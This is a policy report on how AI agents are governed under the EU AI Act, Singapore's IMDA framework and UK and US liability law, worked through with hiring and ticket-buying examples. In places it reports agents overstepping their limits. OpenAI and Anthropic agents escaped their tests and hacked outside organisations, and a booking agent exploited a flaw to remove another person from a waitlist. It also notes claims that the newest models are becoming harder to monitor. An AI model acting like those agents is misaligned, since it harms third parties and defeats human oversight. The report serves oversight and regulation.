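Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace what it did and identify risks. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. For an agent, a useful log would include every tool call and its result, but the Act doesn't specify this.

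Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, overrule its output and stop it. The oversight required depends on the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The Act therefore doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance, and it may be enough for someone to review only the exceptional cases. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

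Nannini and colleagues argue that a person must approve an irreversible action, such as making a payment or emailing an outsider, before the agent takes it if a mistake would create an unacceptable risk. To avoid delays, the agent could continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer. They also argue that the limits on an agent should be set outside the model. A model may ignore an instruction not to delete emails, but an agent with read-only access to an inbox can't delete anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are an example of why instructions aren't enough.

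Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after it is sold. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit drops to 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count.

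### The overseer's job

Under Articles 14 and 26, someone at the provider has to design the overseer's screen, alerts and stop button, and someone at the deployer has to use them. The Act leaves most of the deployer's work undefined. It doesn't require a particular qualification or limit how many cases one person can handle. It also doesn't specify whether a contractor can do the job or whether the overseer can stop the system without asking a manager.

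In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained who the human in the loop is or how anyone would enforce the requirement to have one. McClune thinks many companies give the role to someone already on staff. There are no figures to back this up, but the Act allows it.

Workload is probably the most important omission. A recruiter with 30 hours a week to review 600 rejections has three minutes for each, but only 18 seconds for each if there are 6,000. In both cases the employer could claim to have assigned a trained person with the authority to overrule the agent. A regulator would probably object to 18 seconds, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight, but it is hard to predict the minimum time it would accept.

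The Act fines the companies for these failures, not the overseer personally, but the overseer may still get the blame at work. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that overseers could become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

### What applies now

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It also moved the start for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether Articles 14 and 26 improve oversight.

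The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. This could exempt a lot of older software for years, but probably fewer agents, because their builders often replace the underlying models.

The bans on harmful practices have applied since February 2025, and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, mentions agents as well as chatbots. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

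### A hiring agent

Suppose a supermarket chain buys an agent to recruit warehouse staff. The agent searches professional networks for candidates, screens and ranks the applications, books interviews with the best applicants and rejects the rest. A software firm built the agent on a model from an AI laboratory.

If a supermarket uses an agent to find, screen and rank job candidates and schedule interviews, the search alone would make the agent high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a recruitment agency's tool that looks for candidates on social media and job boards, which counts as high-risk even though recruiters choose the criteria. Screening and ranking would also be enough by themselves. Scheduling software is normally exempt, but here it is part of an agent that has already chosen whom to interview, so the supermarket would do best to treat the whole agent as one high-risk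 system.

| Party | Main duties now | Added from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory (model provider) | Give the software firm technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, also assess risks and report serious incidents | None specific to hiring |
| Software firm (system provider) | Design the agent so that applicants who interact with it know it is AI | Assess conformity, build in logging and oversight tools, monitor the agent after sale, report serious incidents |
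| Supermarket (deployer) | Follow data protection law on automated decisions | Assign competent overseers, keep logs, tell applicants about the agent, suspend it if it presents a risk |
| Recruiter (overseer) | None under the Act | None personally, but carries out the supermarket's oversight |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts the rejections. It generally bars companies from making decisions that significantly affect people by automated means alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If the agent rejects applicants without a recruiter looking at them, the supermarket may already be breaking the law. Having a recruiter approve every rejection without reading it probably wouldn't solve the problem.

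Suppose that in 2028 the agent starts marking down applicants with gaps in their employment, which excludes many women who took time off to raise children. A recruiter who checks rejections one at a time might find each of them reasonable. To spot the pattern, the overseer has to compare the results for men and women, which requires statistics as well as individual files.

Once the supermarket finds the problem, it must stop using the agent and inform the software firm and the authority. If the agent's use has breached EU equality law, the software firm must also report a serious incident. Rejected applicants can ask the supermarket to explain the agent's role, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation. They would need to sue for that under equality law, since the EU's Product Liability Directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, not discrimination.

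If the employer were a public hospital, it would also have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change the provider didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This rule works well for software updates, which have a date and a version number, but an agent's behaviour can change without an update.

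Nannini and colleagues see no problem with changes that the provider foresaw and tested, such as an agent choosing between documented tools or using information from earlier in a session. An agent whose model keeps learning from its users may need a new assessment. The hardest case is an agent that builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools, and gradually moves away from the behaviour its provider assessed. For example, the hiring agent might remember whom recruiters have picked and start to favour similar applicants, although nobody has changed the software.

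Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider has to show that its agent still behaves within the limits the provider assessed. A provider that can't detect drift can't show this, so it can't meet the requirements on oversight, accuracy, logging and monitoring. They conclude that companies can't currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market.

This is right, but mainly because of the word "untraceable". A provider that can't tell whether its agent still complies can't demonstrate that it does. The paper doesn't estimate how many agents this rules out, which is the more important question. A builder could avoid much of the drift in a hiring agent by fixing the model version and clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy.

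Nannini and colleagues recommend managing any remaining drift by taking regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing the agent when the difference passes a set threshold. They admit that nobody has published adequate methods for doing this with multi-agent systems. They were premature in calling their conclusion the current legal position in April 2026, because the high-risk duties had not started.

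The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, seems less worried. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, so the same rules apply to them. The paper also finds that agents meet every part of the definition. The two positions are compatible because a law can cover a product that is unable to comply with it.

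The main disagreement is over whether agents need their own guidance. Nannini and colleagues complain that providers have to manage without it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids from outside experts to help evaluate agents' safety and security, so it may well move closer to the paper's position.

### Rules for the underlying models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which don't depend on what an agent is for. Every provider must document its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and any others the Commission designates. The AI Office has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation.

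Providers of these models must test them, report serious incidents and keep them secure. They must also reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Most leading Western laboratories have signed it, but Meta has not (Euronews, 2026).

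A company that builds an agent on another company's model usually doesn't take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes them on only if it retrains the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The software firm in the hiring example would use far less.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web. The Commission had less leverage before August, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

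### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test of these powers involves the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

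By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal proceedings could open in December or January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

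Any fine may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so legal experts questioned in October whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

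The Commission's best argument probably rests on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if the Act did not apply to anything before release. The Commission could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test isolated.

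The exemption may also apply differently to OpenAI's two models. GPT-5.6 Sol already had customers, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that testing it was pre-release research, even though the test version had weaker safeguards. The unreleased model, which caused most of the damage, fits the exemption much better.

A narrow exemption might discourage companies from testing their models for dangerous abilities, even though the Act requires this testing for the most powerful models. A broad exemption would leave unreleased models largely outside the Act while developers test them with weakened safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during this kind of testing. The exemption's drafters probably weren't thinking of models that escape their tests, so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how far the exemption goes.

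## Singapore's voluntary framework for companies that deploy agents

Singapore relies on voluntary guidance for much of what the EU will require by law. On 22 January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that oversees the country's digital industries, issued a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build or buy them. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA's parent ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes the framework as the first of its kind.

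IMDA updated the framework on 20 May, using feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), includes 15 case studies. Its four parts cover limits on the agent, human accountability, technical controls and the people who use the agent.

### Setting limits beforehand

Before deploying an agent, a company should assess how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. Mistakes do more harm when the agent handles sensitive data or takes irreversible actions. They are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, reads the open web or works with other agents. For some tasks, ordinary software that follows fixed steps is better.

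The company should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers limits set outside the model over instructions that the model might fail to follow.

Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central list of agents and their permissions helps the company find and remove agents it no longer needs. An agent generally shouldn't have more access than the person who authorises it, so that a junior clerk can't use one to read the payroll. IMDA admits that current identity systems don't work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents.

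Dayos, a Singapore automation company, applied this approach to its own IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request by the harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

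Dayos treats password resets and access requests as low-risk because they are reversible, which seems to understate the risk. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can lock the account again, but it can't take back what the impostor has read. Dayos has the requester confirm the agent's solution, but this doesn't protect the company if the requester is the impostor.

### Dividing responsibility

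IMDA's general rule is that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for the agents' actions. The framework suggests how to divide the work.

| Party | What the framework recommends |
|---|---|
| Model developers and outside suppliers | Few direct recommendations. The deployer should agree security, performance and data protection terms with them |
| Deployer's leaders | Decide what agents may be used for, what data they can reach and how staff escalate problems |
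| Deployer's product team | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
| Deployer's security team | Set minimum protections and regularly try to break them |
| Staff who use the agent | Attend training, follow the usage policy and report faults |
| Customers who deal with the agent | Check the information it gives them |

Deployers depend heavily on what their suppliers agree to. A bank can insist that a supplier log every tool call, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms. IMDA advises deployers in that position to find another solution or limit what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data. The framework doesn't settle who compensates an outsider whom the agent harms.

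### Overseers who trust the agent too much

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch everything agents do at scale. It therefore recommends requiring human approval before certain actions, including high-stakes ones, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual ones such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also require approval for other actions, such as purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, because few people will read a long log before approving.

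Even a well-designed checkpoint can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. IMDA suggests tracking how often overseers reject or change the agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Overseers need to know how agents typically fail and have enough expertise to judge the work. Someone who can't program, for instance, would struggle to judge whether to approve an agent's code.

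These measures are useful but ambiguous. An overseer who approves 99 requests out of 100 may have stopped paying attention or may be supervising a very good agent. A company could find out which by adding deliberately bad requests and counting how many the overseer catches.

The Chinese technology company Tencent contributed a case study on CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. By default, CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and the approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to fetch web pages or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Users and organisations can loosen these settings for low-risk projects, such as a prototype with no access to live systems.

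CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, it states that it will save a compressed copy and leave the original unchanged. This makes commands easier to approve, but the explanation may be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the command.

Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, so it lasts longer than approval to edit a file, even though a shell command can do far more damage. To compensate, Tencent monitors commands, and CodeBuddy can ask again if one looks suspicious, even if it resembles a command the user has already approved. The engineer then relies on the software to recognise dangerous commands. The case study doesn't report how often it does, or how often engineers reject a command.

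### Testing and staged rollout

IMDA recommends testing the steps an agent takes as well as its final output. Google and three Singapore agencies did this with an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers found from its logged reasoning that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include all the information it had. In a separate test, an agent that checked the safety of chatbots sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when given malicious instructions.

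Because tests can't cover everything, companies should introduce agents gradually. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds Singapore's digital public services, did this with two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. In October 2025 it gave them to its own staff, whom it could train. Staff could use the agents only on non-critical systems that held less data, and could not connect them to outside tools. During this phase GovTech set up central logging, built a way to connect agents to approved tools and had testers attack its safeguards.

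The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case study. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. It also planned to allow connections to outside tools one at a time, starting with the design program Figma. GovTech had found that approving commands tired people out, so it let users run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where some commands need no approval. This is sensible if the sandbox keeps the agents contained. GovTech doesn't state what results the first phase needed before the second could start, so it is hard to tell whether poor results would have stopped the expansion.

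The company should log what an agent does once it is in use, and should decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one may require stopping the agent until a person has looked at it. If an action needs approval and nobody is available, the system should refuse it. Changes to the agent also need review, and a new underlying model may need a full review.

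IMDA launched a kit on 14 October to help companies test agents, developed with more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. On the same day, IMDA announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. Agents themselves still don't need a certificate. IMDA's acknowledgements list four of the five companies as contributors to the framework, so these four can now earn money from companies that follow advice they helped write.

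### What users need to know

Companies should tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check everything an agent tells them. This is reasonable for an accountant using an agent at work, but a customer who could easily check an airline's refund policy would have little reason to ask the agent about it.

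Employees who work with agents need training as well. IMDA worries that agents will take over the simple tasks that new staff learn from, leaving nobody able to do the work when the agent fails. It advises companies to identify the core skills of each job and make sure employees keep practising them.

These measures do little for people who don't use the agent. Chee reports that an agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. Telling users what the agent could do wouldn't have helped that person, but strict limits on the agent's access might have.

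### What binds a company that ignores the framework

The framework carries no penalty, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. In October 2025 an MP asked about plans to regulate agents, and MDDI (2025) replied that existing laws cover many of the risks. One such law, the Personal Data Protection Act, requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal data. A company whose agent leaks customer records can therefore be fined, even though it was free to ignore IMDA's advice on access controls.

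Existing law offers less protection when no personal data is involved. If the supermarket with the hiring agent were in Singapore, the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act would still require it to hire fairly, but the framework's advice to have a trained overseer and keep logs would be optional. Without logs, rejected applicants might struggle to prove what the agent had done. A claimant could cite the framework in a negligence case, but IMDA says organisations should "consider" most of its measures, so a company could argue that it considered and rejected them.

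Banks and insurers face more pressure. On 7 October the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions. The guidelines are not law, but banks have good reason to follow them because MAS licenses banks. They take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions will also have to answer for AI supplied by other companies (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

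There is little evidence that companies follow IMDA's framework. More than 60 companies gave feedback and some contributed case studies, but they volunteered and chose what to report. Dayos, for example, states that its helpdesk agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. IMDA doesn't publish how many companies have adopted the framework or compare their accident rates with those of other companies. When an MP asked in February how the government would audit AI models against its governance framework, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and didn't describe any audit.

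### Guidance or statute

The government's main argument for guidance is that it doesn't yet know enough to write good rules. In July the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026). The same month, MDDI (2026) argued that initially non-binding guidelines can give regulators useful feedback for later policy. It said it would regulate where existing measures are inadequate and it can design a suitable response.

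Guidance is faster to revise than law. IMDA revised its framework within four months, adding measures such as tracking how often overseers reject an agent's actions, while the EU has postponed its high-risk duties. If Singapore had passed a law in January instead, it might have locked in a form of approval that GovTech found too tiring a few months later.

Some MPs have pressed the government on when law would replace guidance. In May, Sylvia Lim asked how it would ensure accountability when companies have no explicit duty to disclose that an agent is dealing with the public. She also asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) cited the framework's advice on approval and transparency and promised to keep monitoring how companies use agents, but did not say what would prompt enforceable standards. In July, Alex Yeo asked what risk thresholds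 would justify regulation. The ministry listed considerations, including the type of harm, but gave no thresholds.

The MPs' questions expose a weakness in voluntary guidance, which works best on companies that are already careful. The government can't learn much about the others unless it requires them to report. It could keep the framework voluntary but make companies report serious incidents involving agents, which would give it evidence for deciding when to add further requirements. Singapore already has incident reporting rules, but the ministers haven't said whether those rules cover every company that deploys an agent.

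Pressure for binding rules has grown since an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian health database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. No Singapore agency had reported a similar attack, but ministers told Parliament in October that they were reviewing existing rules to account for agents' greater autonomy, and urged companies to take care in the meantime (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Teo has also suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

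In November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and permissions. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government supports the aim but will first work with industry and see whether a registry is needed. GovTech is already building an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. A national registry would help people harmed by a registered agent find its owner, but careless companies might not register unless the law required it.

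## Who bears the loss when an agent buys or pays for someone

Suppose a woman in London asks her personal AI agent to buy one £200 concert ticket. The seller's website is slow to confirm the order, so the agent treats the purchase as failed and keeps retrying. By the time the first confirmation arrives, it has bought ten non-refundable tickets on her saved card. She has paid £2,000 instead of £200, so her loss is £1,800, less whatever she recovers by reselling the extra nine.

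A registry like the one proposed in Singapore wouldn't help her, because everyone knows whose agent this was, and the US bills on hacking wouldn't help either, because the agent didn't break into anything. The loss could fall on her, on the company that supplies the agent, on her bank or on the ticket seller. Her starting position is fairly clear, because the money has left her account and she has to find a legal reason for somebody else to give it back. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who is liable "wide open", which is true of several of the claims she could make.

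### Why the purchase probably binds her

English law generally judges an agreement by how it would look to a reasonable person on the other side. The seller received ten orders with the right name and card details and couldn't see what she had told her agent. Courts have long taken this approach to machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal treated a car park's automatic ticket machine as making an offer for its owner, with no employee present.

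Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The name is slightly misleading, because in law an agent is normally a person who agrees to act for somebody else (the principal) and under that person's control, and software can't agree to anything. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, therefore treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

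The difference between a legal agent and a tool affects who bears the loss on the nine extra tickets. If she had sent a human assistant, the assistant would have had actual authority to buy only one ticket. The other purchases would bind her only if she had given the seller reason to think the assistant was allowed to make them, which lawyers call apparent authority. Without it, the seller would have to claim against the assistant for acting without permission.

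If courts applied the same rule to an AI agent, which nobody can sue, the seller could end up with nine unpaid tickets and no one to recover the money from. Treating the agent as her tool avoids this by making her responsible for whatever it does with her card. That is harsh, but she was the one who chose the agent.

She might escape the contract if the seller knew she was making a mistake. Ten identical orders from one account in two minutes look like a mistake, but probably no employee saw them. Singapore's highest court considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The court judged what the side that profited knew mainly by what its programmer had known when writing the software. It found no knowledge of a mistake, so the exchange was wrong to cancel the trades.

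The concert-goer would probably lose under that test, because whoever programmed the checkout page knew nothing about her. But the programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. A court could reason differently about an AI agent whose programmer couldn't have predicted what it would do.

### Why an agent is harder to control than an employee

Kolt argues that agency law and the economics of delegation help identify what can go wrong, even though software isn't a legal agent. An agent may have information its user lacks. It has discretion over how to carry out an instruction, may not act in the user's interests, and may pass work on to other agents. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use and when it should check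 back with the user. Even "buy one ticket" doesn't specify what to do when a payment seems to have failed.

An agent that makes no mistakes may still be disloyal to its user. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards products that suit them less but earn a business more. A user who pays £230 for a ticket that was available elsewhere for £200 may never find out, so she is much less likely to complain than the woman with ten tickets.

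People usually use incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control those who act for them. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, which operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

An employer can offer a human buyer a bonus for staying within budget, but a bonus doesn't motivate an AI agent. Its developer can train it to avoid duplicate purchases, but it may learn a slightly different rule, such as avoiding two purchases with the same order number. Monitoring is difficult because the agent can place ten orders before its user looks at her phone. A log would show her what it bought but might not show why. A human assistant who wastes £1,800 may lose the job, which warns others to be careful, but switching off an AI agent neither recovers the money nor deters other copies of it.

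These difficulties mostly concern the software; the company that supplies it still responds to financial incentives. A £250 spending limit enforced by the bank would also have stopped the second purchase, whatever the agent was trying to do. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. For a purchase like this one, visibility would require at least a reliable record of what the agent did and for whom.

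### Claims against the seller and the bank

UK consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 make an exception for leisure services on a specific date, such as concerts. Another rule in the regulations, which looks more promising, requires a website to make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges having to pay, usually by clicking a button labelled, for example, "pay now". If the site doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

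It is unclear whether a click by an AI agent counts as the consumer's own acknowledgement. If it doesn't, consumers could back out of almost any purchase their agents make, and shops would quickly block agents. A court would probably want to avoid that result by treating the click as the consumer's own.

The seller could easily have prevented the loss by limiting each customer to four tickets or asking about repeated orders. Either would be a sensible design rule, but the seller isn't liable to her just because it did neither.

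Her claim against the bank depends on whether she authorised the payments. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't consent to. If she approved each one in her banking app, she has little chance of a refund. If she gave the agent standing permission to use her card, the bank can argue that she consented to whatever the agent bought, while she can argue that she consented to only one ticket. The regulations predate this kind of agent and don't settle the point.

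The UK's main protections for card users and fraud victims don't fit this case well. Banks must reimburse many scam victims, but nobody deceived the buyer. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly liable for a seller's breach of contract on items costing more than £100, but this seller supplied exactly what the agent ordered.

### Claims against the agent company

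Her best claim is probably against the company that supplied the agent. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill. Repeating a payment without checking whether the first one went through looks careless. Payment software has long attached a unique reference to each purchase so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer again.

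The company could respond that the seller's website didn't accept such references, or that she had switched off the setting that made the agent ask before buying. The second argument is stronger if the app clearly explained the risk. To answer either argument, she would need the agent's log, which the company holds. She would also have to take reasonable steps to reduce her loss, such as trying to resell the tickets.

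She might be worse off if the agent were free. The Act's rights over the quality of digital content mostly depend on having paid for it. A court would also first have to decide whether she and the company had a contract for a service.

If a different company developed the underlying model, she has no contract with that developer. She could sue it for negligence, but English courts, like many American ones, rarely allow such claims for purely financial loss. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. In the ticket case, the gap may matter little if she can recover from the agent company and that company has a decent contract with the developer. If the agent company is a start-up that has run out of money, she has nobody else to pursue.

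### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

A company can try to settle these questions in advance through its terms and conditions. According to press reports in October 2026, JPMorgan's terms make the customer bear losses caused by agents. The bank's position is understandable, since it didn't choose the agent, can't inspect it and may see only a valid login and a normal payment. If banks had to refund every purchase that a customer's agent got wrong, they would be insuring other companies' software.

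The customer can't inspect the agent, and a bank is much better placed to add a spending limit or a delay before unusual payments. If the customer bears the whole loss, the bank has less reason to add these protections.

US law may partly support such terms. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, limits what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers from their accounts. The limit doesn't cover transfers by a person the customer gave the means of access to, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It is uncertain whether software can count as that "person", so a customer who shares a login with an agent can't safely assume they are protected.

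In the UK, a bank can't use its terms to remove a consumer's right to a refund for unauthorised payments, but it could try to define authorisation so broadly that it includes anything an agent does with the customer's login. An agent company can't exclude its duty to take reasonable care, or limit compensation to less than the customer paid for the service. For an agent that costs £20 a month, that minimum is far below £1,800. A cap above the minimum still has to be fair, and nobody knows how low a cap a court would accept for an agent with access to a customer's card.

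The CMA addressed such terms in a statement on 24 November, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK (CMA, 2026). It said terms must match the advertising and contain no "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". The CMA had spent several weeks discussing Muse with Meta, which changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA did not say what Meta changed, so other companies can't use the changes as a model.

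The CMA also expects suppliers to tell people about an agent's limitations and give them easy control over what it can do alone. It encourages users to check the approval settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards. This is good advice, but it could also help a company defend itself, because a user who chose full autonomy after a clear warning would find it harder to blame the company when the agent spent her money without asking.

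### When the agent works for the business

The law is clearer when a company uses software to deal with its own customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

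Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The airline also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

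*Moffatt v Air Canada* is a useful but weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, so the case didn't test whether a company must honour a purchase or refund that its agent makes by mistake.

A later US case could extend responsibility to a software supplier. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on behalf of employers. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the claim could continue. Employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, so the company itself, rather than its software, could be their agent under discrimination law. The ruling was preliminary and took the applicant's allegations as true, so it didn't establish that Workday had discriminated.

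These rulings wouldn't necessarily help the concert-goer. Air Canada was liable for its own chatbot, and by the same reasoning she would be liable to the seller for what her agent does. She might then try to recover her loss from the agent company, but neither case involved that kind of dispute.

### What UK regulators have settled

UK regulators take the same view of business responsibility as the tribunal did. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way" as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

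The guidance also creates work, because somebody with appropriate experience should regularly review a refund agent's conversations with customers and check that it applies the right time limits and amounts. If the agent keeps failing to apply the shop's extended returns policy, the business must correct it quickly. The CMA doesn't require a person to approve every refund, so a shop can use supervision by exception. It also doesn't set a minimum number of conversations to review, which leaves the same uncertainty about workload as the EU's rules on overseers.

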